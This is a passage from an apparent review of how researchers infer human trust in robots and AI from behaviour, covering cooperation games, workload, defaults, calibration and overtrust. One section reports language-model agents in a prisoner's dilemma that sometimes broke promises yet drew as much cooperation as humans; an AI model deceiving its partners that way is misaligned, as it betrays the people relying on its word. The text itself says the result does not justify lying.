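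The comparison between countries also shows that more trust doesn't always mean more cooperation. Among second players, 83% of Americans and 70% of Japanese had predicted that the AI would cooperate with them, but the Japanese players cooperated with it more often (56% versus 34%). On a scale from 0 to 6, players who exploited a cooperative AI in either game rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Guilt may explain part of the difference in cooperation, but players rated it after seeing the outcome, so the ratings cannot prove that it affected their choices.

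### Language models as partners

Language models can negotiate with people in ordinary sentences, which the earlier algorithms could not. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 people. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing whether to cooperate. Some played with other people, and the rest played with language-model agents that the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, slightly favouring their own.

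The cooperative agents kept every promise. People rated them as more trustworthy than human partners but cooperated with them significantly less, by about half a standard deviation. A researcher who used the cooperation rate to measure trust would have wrongly concluded that people trusted the human partners more. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, although these agents sometimes broke their promises. Among people who played with humans, those who thought their partners more trustworthy cooperated more. With agents, perceived intelligence and fairness predicted cooperation instead.

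Wang and colleagues fitted a curve in which people's cooperation first rises as agents break more promises and then falls. This does not show that an agent should lie occasionally, because the fair agents differed from the cooperative ones in everything they wrote, not only in how often they broke promises. People may have cooperated less with the cooperative agents because they learned that they would lose nothing by defecting. The main results were the same when the researchers did not tell people whether their partners were machines, so labeling the partners cannot explain them alone.

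*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that labelling a partner human or AI made little difference. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and predicted their partner's choice. Under both labels, nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. The other two combinations, expecting cooperation but defecting and expecting defection but cooperating, each made up about 10% to 20% of cases. Most choices matched what the player expected, but very roughly a fifth of the people who cooperated expected their partner to defect.

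These results conflict with the earlier experiments, in which people cooperated less when they knew that their partner was a machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) supports the earlier findings. In all five of its games, including a trust game, people made decisions that lowered payoffs when a language model replaced their partner. The size of the effect probably depends on the country, the game and the machine's behaviour, so a cooperation rate from one experiment is a poor predictor of how people will treat machines in another.

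In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 participants played repeated games with partners presented as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. Besides the cooperation rate, the study measured how long people took to decide, how often they cooperated unprompted, and how far they tolerated a partner that was trying to restore trust. These measures could help to distinguish a player who forgives a defection from one who expected it, though 30 people are too few for precise estimates.

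### Whether cooperation needs trust

In "Can We Trust Trust?", the last chapter of *Trust*, a collection he edited in 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as the probability that one person assigns to another's taking a particular action. We trust someone when we think they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperating with them to be worth considering. The 43% in the trust game is a threshold of this kind. According to Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life*, Gambetta also argues that trusting people can make them behave in the way that would have justified trusting them.

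Cook, Hardin and Levi (2005) argue in *Cooperation without trust?* that cooperation does not usually depend on trust. In their view, one person trusts another when she believes the other has an incentive to act in her interest or take her interests to heart. People rarely know enough about strangers to believe this, yet they buy from them and work beside them every day. Laws, professional rules and the design of organisations make the other party reliable enough. They describe trust as something that may complement these institutions but not replace them.

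Part of the disagreement is over what "trust" means. A customer might expect a bank to return her money only because a regulator would punish it otherwise. Gambetta's definition can count this as trust, because she assigns a high probability to the bank's good behaviour. Cook and colleagues would attribute her expectation to the regulator rather than to trust in the bank. *Risk and Trust* traces a third usage to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used "trust" to mean confidence in other people's cooperation when a powerful authority enforces it.

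Suppose a warehouse manager orders a worker to carry glass panels with a robot. She carries 200 panels in a week and never refuses, so her cooperation rate is 100%. Let p be the probability she assigns to the robot holding up its end of a panel. If a panel carried safely is worth 1 to her and an injury is worth −20, the expected value of carrying a panel is p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20. The lowest p at which she would agree depends on how bad refusing would be for her.

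| What refusing would cost her | She carries the panel if p is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| 10 (a reprimand and lost shifts) | 48% |
| 20 (her job) | 0% |

If she could refuse freely, carrying 200 panels with the robot would show that she trusted it a great deal. If refusing would lead to a reprimand and lost shifts, it would show only that she thought the robot had a better than roughly even chance of holding on. If she would be fired for refusing, it would show nothing about her trust, because she would have carried the panels even with a robot she was almost sure would drop them.

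Gambetta's account holds in this test only in a weak form. The worker's cooperation still shows that her trust is above a threshold, but the manager sets the threshold and can set it so low that everyone meets it. Cook and colleagues better describe the third row, where the manager's power replaces trust entirely. The worker may also rely on things other than the robot, such as an inspector who has checked it or an employer who would pay for an injury. Researchers therefore need to know what the worker would have lost by refusing before they can learn anything about trust from a shared task.

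### A partner with no interests of its own

Cook and colleagues' definition requires the trusted party to have incentives, such as wanting to keep a job or a good name. The robot has none, so on their view the worker can trust only the people behind it, such as the manager, the manufacturer or the programmer. Lee and See's definition still applies to the robot itself, because it concerns only whether an agent will help someone reach her goals.

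Gambetta's claim that trust can create its own justification also applies less well to robots. A new colleague may take more care when he sees that the worker relies on him, but a robot won't grip more firmly because she trusts it, unless it has been programmed to respond to what she does, as S# was.

Exploiting a machine seems to hurt nobody if the machine has no interests. In Karpus and colleagues' games, a second player who took 100 points from an AI left it with nothing, but an AI has no use for points. Fairness and guilt therefore give the player less reason to cooperate, though the player may still fear retaliation if the machine is programmed to retaliate. As a result, people who trust a human and a machine equally may cooperate with them at very different rates.

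Often, though, a machine serves another person's interests. In some treatments of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, the partner was a person who had handed the decision to the language model, and people still treated the model worse. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, who worked on both of Karpus and colleagues' studies, gives the example of traffic. If drivers refuse to let self-driving cars join a road, the cars will cause traffic jams that delay their passengers and everyone behind them.

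Karpus and colleagues say they studied machines that somebody else uses, not tools that help people reach their own goals. This limits what we can learn from the games about a search robot and its operator, who both need the victim found. A player in a game doubts whether her partner will choose to cooperate, while the operator doubts whether the robot is able to. The operator also gains nothing by exploiting the robot. A high cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore not show that an operator trusts her robot on stairs.

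Some shared tasks let people choose how much to depend on their partner, which is closer to the operator's problem. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) used a game in which two players divide a set of resources. They can settle on a fair but wasteful division, which the researchers call "aloof cooperation", or on a fair and efficient one. Both count as cooperation, but only the efficient one exposes a player to much harm if her partner lets her down. The warehouse worker can make a similar choice without disobeying her manager, by letting the robot take half the weight or by carrying nearly all of it herself with the robot's arm underneath.

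## Inferring trust from behaviour: what else produces the same numbers

Suppose an operator leaves one robot's autonomy on for 50 minutes of an hour-long search and another's for 30. To conclude that she trusts the first robot more, a researcher needs three premises:

1. Trust affects how long she leaves the autonomy on.
2. Nothing else that affects it differed between the two searches.
3. She had a real choice about taking over.

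If all three are true, the extra 20 minutes show greater trust. The same argument applies to the cooperation rate, where the behaviour is following or helping the robot instead of leaving its autonomy on.

### How closely behaviour follows rated trust

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship past another one while an automated aid advised them which way to turn. After 40 encounters, the students rated how much they had trusted the aid. In the first experiment, this rating correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed the advice. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 for students who could see how confident the aid was in each recommendation and 0.67 for those who could not. Squaring these correlations shows that trust and compliance shared 20%, 35% and 45% of their variance.

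The figures are imprecise. The second experiment had 56 students, so with 28 in each group the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.28 to 0.79 and 0.40 to 0.83. The direction of causation is also uncertain because, as in the virtual evacuation, people rated their trust afterwards and may have fitted the rating to what they had done. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on automation makes people trust it more, because they want to trust what they depend on.

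Most studies have found weaker relationships between trust and dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A researcher who judged from behaviour alone would therefore tend to underestimate how much a change in reliability had affected trust.

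Trust can affect how much each person uses the autonomy even when trust and use correlate weakly across people. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 9 and leaves the autonomy on for 50% of a mission, while a colleague rates his at 5 and leaves it on for 80%. After a fault, both ratings fall by 2 points and both shares fall by 20 percentage points. Each operator uses the autonomy less when trust falls, but the one with the lower ratings still uses it more. He may be worse at driving, or he may give lower ratings for the same level of trust.

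### Cases where the two come apart

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes a study in which behaviour changed but rated trust did not. Eighty people judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings, collected every ten pictures, did not change significantly in either group. The rate at which people switched answers rose when the aid improved and fell when it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

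This looks like dependence that follows reliability without trust, but the switch rate could change even if people ignored how reliable the aid was. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70% of the time. When she and the aid disagree, she switches to its answer 50% of the time if she is wrong and 40% if she is right, because she tends to feel less sure of her wrong answers. In 100 pictures with an aid that is 50% reliable, she is wrong in 15 disagreements and right in 35, so her switch rate is (7.5 + 14) / 50 = 43%. If the aid is always right, she is wrong in all 30 disagreements, and her switch rate rises to 50% although she treats the aid as before.

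*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) gives weak evidence that rated trust can also change while behaviour stays the same. In this online study, 100 people identified emotions in photographs of faces with the help of a partner presented as an AI, a robot or a human. For each photograph, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant chose whether to answer or let the partner answer. Presenting the partner as human raised rated trust (a standardised effect of 0.16, p = 0.01) but had no significant effect on how often people chose it (0.12, p = 0.07). The evidence is weak because the two effects are almost the same size.

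Better evidence comes from a 2019 online experiment with 400 people, reported by Xie, Bodala and colleagues in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. In a series of scenarios, participants could let a simulated drone choose where to go or take over. Half believed that another person was making the drone's choices, although the same software made them for everyone. This half reported significantly more trust than the others (p = 0.01), but did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

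### Self-report is no gold standard

When ratings and behaviour disagree, the ratings may be wrong. People who thought they were working with another person may have given a higher rating out of politeness. If so, how much they delegated would be better evidence of what they believed. A researcher who rejects behaviour as a measure because it correlates poorly with a questionnaire assumes that the questionnaire measures trust well.

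Two questionnaires meant to measure trust in the same partner can give conflicting results. Maehigashi and Yamada's participants rated their trust on one scale during the task and on another afterwards. The two ratings correlated at 0.40 for the robot partner, but the correlations for the AI (−0.11) and the human (−0.16) were not significant.

Part of the problem is that it can be unclear what trust questions measure. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, say many surveys mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which people defined the same words differently and found some questions ambiguous. In the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation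 in Automation Reliability*, people who trusted a system more also rated it as much easier to use, so a trust rating may partly reflect whether somebody likes the system.

Random error in either measure also lowers the correlation between them. If a statistician calls the share of a measure's variance that is not random error its reliability, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of behaviour).

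Suppose a single trust question has a reliability of 0.6 and a compliance rate has a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.85 would then appear as 0.85 × √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.59, which is what Pharmer and colleagues found in one of their groups, so their results are compatible with trust strongly influencing compliance. Measurement noise of this size cannot explain the weakest relationships, because an observed correlation of 0.10 would mean a true one of only 0.14.

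The objection does not rescue behaviour as a measure. If the questionnaires are poor, researchers have less evidence that behaviour follows trust, not more.

### Workload

An operator with a second task may leave a robot's autonomy on because she has no time to take over. Suppose that each point on a 10-point trust scale adds 5 percentage points to the share of time she leaves the autonomy on, and that a second task adds 15. On Monday she only supervises the robot, and the autonomy stays on 70% of the time. On Tuesday she also has to answer the radio, and it stays on 80% of the time. The second task should have raised the share to 85%, so her trust must have fallen by one point. A researcher who did not know about the radio would conclude that her trust had risen by two points.

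Pharmer and colleagues write that high workload may raise compliance without affecting trust. Patton ran three experiments on when people choose to use automation. In the first, a warehouse task with an easier and a harder version, difficulty had no effect on use. The second was a task of detecting hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, which repeated the ship task, people's sense of how heavy their workload was influenced how much they used the automation. Two groups given the same number of tasks may therefore not be comparable, because the tasks may feel harder to one group.

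Workload may affect trust as well. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust in automation increases with task difficulty. If so, some of the extra reliance under heavy workload comes from trust, and statistically removing the whole effect of workload would remove that part too.

Harder tasks don't always produce more compliance. Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on the aid more when it was hard to see which way to turn, but compliance fell from 81% in the easiest encounters to 73% and then 64% in the hardest. They had programmed the aid to make more mistakes in harder encounters, and they infer that students noticed the mistakes and lost trust. But the students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the study didn't measure whether trust fell as the encounters got harder. The students also saw the advice before they chose, so those who ignored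 it but picked the same turn would have appeared to comply. This would have happened often in the easiest encounters, where the aid was always right and the correct turn was easiest to see.

### Risk and orders

An operator may take over because the risk has risen, even if her trust has not changed, as in the earlier stairwell example. In Webb and Hunt's account of human-robot teams, each situation requires a certain level of trust, and this requirement can rise above what any robot can or should obtain. An operator whose trust stays constant may then reduce a robot's autonomy when, for example, the robot has to choose between continuing its task and helping a civilian.

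Orders can have a similar effect. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before a mission who will control the robots and under what conditions. Under such a plan, the team would have to reduce the autonomy of an unreliable drone flying near civilians, and might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself. If the operators follow the plan, their logs show which situations they met. The plan may reflect someone's trust in the robots, but that person could be a commander who never touches the controls.

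Instructions affected how often students followed the aid in the ship experiments. The researchers taught students that a ship giving way should pass behind the other one, which usually meant turning right. Students followed the aid 82% of the time when it correctly recommended a right turn, but 61% of the time when it correctly recommended a left turn. The students and the aid were the same in both cases, so a difference in overall trust in the aid cannot explain the 21-point gap. Many of those who turned right were probably obeying the rule and would have done so without any advice.

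Telling students how the aid worked seems to have weakened this conflict. In an earlier experiment, the aid did not take the rules into account, and students followed 66% of its recommendations to turn. After the researchers added the rules to its calculations and told students so, students followed 72%. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the increase.

### Defaults and the cost of switching

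A robot's starting mode can affect how long autonomy stays on, because some operators never switch modes. Suppose 40% of operators never switch, and the others keep autonomy on half the time regardless of the starting mode. If the robot starts in autonomous mode, autonomy is on for an average of 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of the time. If it starts in manual mode, the average is 30%. A manufacturer could therefore raise the average by 40 percentage points by changing the starting mode in a software update, without increasing anyone's trust in the robot.

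People may also leave a robot in control to avoid the effort or penalty of taking over. In Xie and colleagues' search task, participants lost 3 points if they took over from the drone. A person who expected to earn 2 more points by choosing the location herself would still have let the drone decide, because taking over would have left her a point worse off. Her decision to delegate shows only that she expected the drone to do less than 3 points worse than she would. With a real robot, taking over might mean walking across a room to reach the controls or spending a minute working out where the robot is.

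Leaving a task to the machine can also take longer. In Maehigashi and Yamada's experiment, longer waits reduced both rated trust and the chance that people chose the partner, and a statistical test suggested that trust accounted for part of the effect on their choices. But people who want to finish quickly have a reason to avoid a 20-second wait, however good the answer is. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a real robot, waiting was more strongly related to choices (a standardised effect of −0.39) than to trust (−0.26), as we would expect if people also disliked losing time. That experiment had only 17 usable participants, so the difference may be due to chance.

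### When there is nothing to fall back on

The warehouse worker who would lose her job for refusing to work with a robot had no real choice. People can also lack a choice because they cannot do the job without the robot. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024), 22 members of the public worked with two small wheeled robots to inspect imaginary gas pipes by scanning codes around a room. Participants could do some of the inspections alone, but five required a robot to scan a second code near the floor, so they had to call one and wait for it.

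For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. Afterwards this group rated its trust at 60.5%, compared with 81.1% in the group whose robots had always responded. The number of joint inspections did not differ significantly, averaging about 4.4 out of 5 (88%) after the interruption and 4.9 (98%) without one. Participants who distrusted the robots still had to use them to finish.

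The group that trusted the robots less sent them about 35 messages per person, compared with 12 in the other group. Its members had to keep calling robots that didn't answer, and they spent longer on the task. A researcher who counted requests for help as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that this group trusted the robots more.

Patton's dissertation suggests that the kind of choice people have matters, as well as whether they have one. When automation is always present and people decide how much to use its advice, its accuracy and the difficulty of the task both affect how much they depend on it. A small body of earlier research on people who can choose whether to switch automation on found that neither factor had an effect, although the combination of trust and self-confidence did. Patton's own workload results cast doubt on part of this contrast. Until researchers understand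 the contrast, they cannot assume that a result about advice also holds for switching autonomy on and off.

### Trust in ability and trust in intentions

Even after ruling out all these other causes, a researcher cannot tell from one number what kind of trust somebody has. An operator may take over because she thinks the robot cannot climb the stairs, or because she thinks it will climb them to save time when she would rather it took a safer route. The takeover looks the same in the log. Improving the robot's tracks could address the first worry but not the second.

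Xie and colleagues designed their drone experiment to separate these two beliefs. They programmed four drones, which were either good or bad at working in poor weather and either sought risk or avoided it. After watching a drone search for targets, people rated its ability, its attitude to risk and their overall trust in it. They then decided whether to let it make maps, which needed the same ability, and whether to let it fight fires, which involved the same attitude to risk. People's beliefs about ability carried over more to mapping, and their beliefs about risk carried over more to firefighting.

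The researchers then used the ratings to predict each decision to delegate. Their logistic regression gives the effect of each belief on the odds of delegating, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the rating of a drone's ability from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds by e^0.94, or about 2.6. The effect of its appetite for risk depended on what the person wanted:

- for people who preferred the safer option, the odds were multiplied by e^(−1.80), or about 0.17;
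- for people who preferred the riskier option, they were multiplied by e^(−1.80 + 3.99), or about 8.9.

In the mapping task, the preference was for accuracy over coverage, not for risk. Two people who agree completely about what a drone is like may therefore make opposite decisions, because the drone shares only one person's goals.

Overall trust did not capture how the drone's perceived intentions affected delegation. Xie and colleagues compared their models with AIC, a score that penalises poor fit and unnecessary variables, so lower is better. The model with only the overall trust rating scored 82 points worse than the full model, and the model with everything except perceived intentions scored 84 points worse. A researcher who wants to predict whether a person will delegate a new kind of task therefore needs to know what that person thinks the robot is trying to do.

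### Trust in one robot and trust in a team

When an operator works with several robots, a researcher must also decide whether to measure her cooperation with each robot or with the whole team. Suppose two robots make the same number of requests and she follows 80% of the total. She may follow 80% of each robot's requests, or all of one robot's and 60% of the other's. The team's cooperation rate is the same in both cases, but she has a reason to replace a robot only in the second.

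Separate figures for each robot help, but they may not measure trust either. In the gas pipe experiment, participants did more joint inspections with the blue robot than with the red one, although the two were practically identical. Most participants set off anticlockwise, as the blue robot did, and 14 of the 22 said they chose which robot to call by how close it was. Closeness also seems to have influenced trust, since one participant said the blue robot seemed more dependable at first because it was "following me". So the blue robot's higher count partly reflects convenience and partly reflects trust that resulted from its route.

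The questionnaire could not separate trust in the two robots because Webb and colleagues analysed one overall trust score for each person. They recommend measuring trust in each robot as well as in the whole system. They also suggest that some people may have lost trust in the communication link rather than the robots. Those people's behaviour during the experiment would look like distrust of the robots, even though they might work happily with the same robots over a better radio.

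Webb and Hunt discuss estimating trust in a team from a network in which each link represents one member's trust in another. If an operator trusts a technician and the technician trusts a robot, the operator is likely to trust the robot too, even if she has never used it. When she leaves its autonomy on, the log might mostly reflect her trust in the technician.

### Whether people and robots move in step

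Webb and colleagues used the same experiment to test a measure that does not require anybody to switch modes or follow a request. They suspected that people move in time with a robot they trust, and less fluently around one that has let them down. Ultrasound beacons on the participant's hard hat and on both robots tracked their movements. The researchers compared the participant's speed with each robot's whenever the two were within 2 metres of each other.

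The statistic, cross-approximate entropy, measures how unpredictable the match between two series is. A computer takes short stretches of the person's speeds, finds similar stretches in the robot's, and counts how often the similarity lasts for one more step. If a share p of the matches continues, the entropy is roughly −ln p, which is 0.11 if 90% continue and 0.69 if half do. A lower value means that the two move more alike.

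For each participant, the researchers subtracted the entropy in the first three minutes from the entropy after the sixth minute, when the robots had started responding again. They compared this change with the change in rated trust from before to after the experiment. Among participants who had experienced the interruption, those who fell further out of step with the blue robot tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot was −0.42 and not significant. In the group without an interruption, both correlations were positive but not significant.

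This is weak evidence for a measure of trust. The tracking data covered only 20 people, and the correlation of −0.65 comes from ten of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to −0.03. The researchers tested four correlations. If trust and movement were unrelated and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

Causes other than trust could also have produced the correlation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people may have found it difficult to get back into a rhythm with the robot after three minutes apart. Also, two experimenters were driving the robots remotely. An experimenter who saw a participant hesitate may have slowed the robot down or driven it differently, which would have changed the entropy regardless of what the participant thought of the robot.

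### Varying one cause at a time

The most direct way to rule out other causes is to design the experiment so that they cannot differ. A researcher who wants to know whether a robot's failure reduces trust can assign operators at random to a robot that has failed or one that has not, and keep the workload, the risk, the instructions and the starting mode the same. If she also varies the workload, she can see whether its effect hides that of the failure. Suppose she obtains these shares of time with the autonomy on:

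| | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has not failed | 70% | 85% |
| Robot has failed | 50% | 83% |

The failure lowers the share by 20 percentage points under a light workload but by only 2 under a heavy one. If she had tested only busy operators, she might have concluded that the failure did not matter. If she had compared operators with little to do before the failure with busy ones after it, the failure would have appeared to increase the use of autonomy.

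Random assignment shows that the failure changed behaviour, but not that it did so by changing trust. The failure might have made the building seem more dangerous, or made the operator more curious about what the robot would do next. To find out whether trust changed, the researcher needs other evidence, such as a trust rating after the failure. Holland and colleagues varied only the aid's reliability, but because they also asked for ratings, they could tell that the change in behaviour might not involve trust.

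### Combining measures

Several imperfect measures are more convincing than one if they agree, but they often don't. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rode in a self-driving golf cart, and their ratings, behaviour and heart rate showed little agreement. In another experiment they describe, ratings and behaviour agreed, with people spending more time watching an automated parking system that they said they trusted less. Stites and colleagues suggest that watching is more clearly connected with trust than heart rate is, since heart rate may reflect stress or workload.

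Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence if they share a cause other than trust. An operator in a smoky building may watch the robot more closely, take over more often and have a faster heartbeat because the building is dangerous. All three measures would then wrongly suggest distrust of the robot.

Webb and Hunt propose another option for experiments, asking people directly whether they want to do part of a task themselves or give it to the robot. This removes the problem of jobs that only a robot can do and the effect of the starting mode, since everyone has to choose. The choice can still depend on how tired people are and whether they think they could do the job better.

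### Models that estimate hidden trust

Some researchers treat trust as a hidden variable and estimate it with a mathematical model. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Lee and Moray, whose participants rated their trust after each of 60 trials with a simulated plant. In this model, trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any faults on both trials, and random variation. The model predicts trust from the machine's record, so researchers don't have to infer it from people's behaviour. But they must know exactly how well the machine worked, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues doubt that the model applies beyond that experiment.

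Gao and Lee's later model links trust to behaviour through a person's preference for automation, which is her trust minus her self-confidence. Her trust moves gradually towards her current belief about the machine's ability, and her self-confidence towards her current belief about her own. Researchers can infer only the difference from her takeovers, so they still have to measure her self-confidence separately.

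Other models use probabilities. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Xu and Dudek published in 2015, estimates a person's trust while she is working with a robot, using her takeovers as evidence. The reasoning behind such an estimate can be shown with two levels of trust, high and low, that are equally likely at the start. Suppose that in a flat corridor an operator takes over 5% of the time if her trust is high and 30% if it is low. By Bayes' rule, if she takes over there, the probability that her trust is high falls to

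0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14%.

On stairs, she might take over 40% of the time if her trust is high and 80% if it is low. A takeover then lowers the probability of high trust only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 33%. If she is so busy that she takes over 2% of the time with high trust and 4% with low trust, leaving the robot alone raises the probability to just 51%. The model can therefore account for risk and workload, unlike a simple count of takeovers.

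Webb and Hunt propose a network of this kind for teams but have not tested it on a mission. Each robot would estimate how much its teammates trusted it from how often they gave it tasks, overrode it, watched it closely, kept their distance or expressed frustration, and possibly from whether they moved in step with it. If the estimate fell, the robot could try to repair the trust, or the team could reduce the robot's autonomy. The designers would need to allow for signs that occur together. For example, smoke in a building could lead people to watch the robot more closely and override it more often, and a model that treated these as separate evidence would count the smoke twice.

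*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that takes human trust into account when it decides what to do. If it estimated that a person's trust was low, it might, for example, begin with a job where a mistake would do little harm. Such planning makes the log harder to interpret. If the robot attempts risky jobs only when it expects the person to let it, the person will rarely take over, and autonomy-on time will partly measure how well the robot chose when to attempt them.

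All these estimates depend on numbers such as the 5% and 30% for the corridor. A researcher can get them by asking people to rate their trust and recording how often those with high and low ratings take over, but then any faults in the ratings carry over into the model. She can instead choose the numbers that best predict the takeovers, but then the hidden variable is whatever best predicts them. If she has left workload or habit out of the model, the variable may mostly reflect one of those instead of trust.

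## Whether the trust is deserved: calibration and overtrust

Even if a researcher could read an operator's trust from a log, she would not know whether the robot deserved it. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A log of that day would show no takeovers, just like the log of a ship on the right course. People also sometimes trust automation too little, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

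### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Suppose a robot correctly reports whether a room is empty 90% of the time. An operator whose trust is well calibrated, meaning it matches the robot's performance, expects the robot to be right about that often. One who expects it to be right every time overtrusts it, and one who expects it to be right 60% of the time undertrusts it, which Lee and See call distrust. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues argue in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that people's trust in a robot teammate must be calibrated, so more trust is not always better.

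Lee and See add two ideas that matter for measurement, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust changes with the robot's capability. If the robot's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% but the operator's estimate falls only from 85% to 80%, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the robot or a particular moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the robot's map but not its arm, or stop trusting its camera when smoke thickens.

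Parasuraman and Riley use separate terms for behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues write in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a US Army report, that operators often do both. Overtrust can lead to misuse, but misuse does not prove overtrust, because people can follow a robot they do not trust, as some did in the virtual evacuation.

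Disuse does not prove undertrust either. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity did not consider how rare the danger was. Suppose a robot checks 1,000 rooms for gas and 10 of them have a leak. Its alarm sounds in 9 of those 10, but also in 99 of the 990 safe rooms. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real. An operator who has learned this may trust each alarm as much as it deserves and still ignore most of them, so her compliance rate would be low. Ignoring the alarms might still be a bad decision, because one leak could kill somebody.

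### Why overtrust raises both measures

Suppose a robot gets 90 of 100 decisions right. People can take over any decision, and they get 80% of those right. Person A accepts all 100 of the robot's decisions. Person B accepts 84 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. Person C accepts 76 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 85% | 85% |
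| Robot's right decisions accepted | 90 of 90 | 84 of 90 | 76 of 90 |
| Robot's wrong decisions accepted | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Decisions taken back | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Right among those taken back | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Team's score | 90 | 96 | 88 |

A has the highest cooperation rate, and B and C have the same rate. But B's team does best, because B took back 15 decisions and got 12 of them right, while the robot had got only 6 of those 15 right. C also took back 15 decisions, but the robot had got most of them right.

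Accepting a wrong decision raises the cooperation rate as much as accepting a right one. If overtrust leads B to accept the other 9 wrong decisions too, B's rate rises from 85% to 94%, but the team's score falls because B would have got about 7 of those 9 right by hand.

A may not be overtrusting the robot. If A knows that the robot is right 90% of the time but cannot tell which decisions are wrong, each decision has a 90% chance of being right if A leaves it alone and an 80% chance if A takes it back, so accepting everything is the best policy. Taking back 10 decisions at random would lower the average score from 90 to 89 (81 + 8). A's trust is well calibrated to the robot's overall record, but A lacks B's ability to spot individual mistakes. A researcher could ask A how many of the 100 decisions the robot got right. An answer of 100 would suggest overtrust, while an answer of 90 would suggest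 that accepting them all was A's best option.

Autonomy-on time has the same weakness. Suppose a robot searches for 60 minutes and is lost for 10 of them. One operator never takes over, so the autonomy is on 100% of the time. Another takes over for 9 of the 10 minutes when the robot is lost and for 2 minutes when it is working well, so the autonomy is on for 49 of the 60 minutes, or 82%. The first operator's figure is higher only because she left the robot running while it was lost and never interrupted it while it was working well.

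### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

The simplest remedy is to calculate separately how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. A accepted 100% of both the right and the wrong decisions. B accepted 84 / 90 = 93% of the right decisions and 10% of the wrong ones, while C accepted 84% and 90%. For the operators above, autonomy was on for 100% of both the good and the bad minutes in the first case, and for 96% of the good minutes and 10% of the bad ones in the second. If the first rate is much higher than the second, the person relied on the robot mainly when it performed well.

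To calculate them, a researcher has to know when the robot was wrong. In a simulation she can program its mistakes, but with a real robot she has to identify them afterwards. If an operator takes over because the robot seems about to enter the wrong corridor, nobody finds out whether it would have. The researcher can score the decisions the operator left alone, but she has to guess at the others, perhaps by replaying the robot's sensor data through its software to see what it would have done next.

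Even with this knowledge, a person can accept a right answer without being influenced by it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who make decisions with advice from AI. In most of these studies, appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The review finds three ways of judging this, which differ mainly in how they use the person's own first answer.

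Suppose two operators, D and E, each decide which of 100 rooms to search. For each room, they give a first answer, see the robot's recommendation, and then give a final answer. The robot is correct for 90 rooms. Each operator's first answers are correct for 80, and her mistakes are independent of the robot's.

| Robot's recommendation and operator's first answer | Rooms | D ends with the robot's answer | E ends with the robot's answer |
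|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
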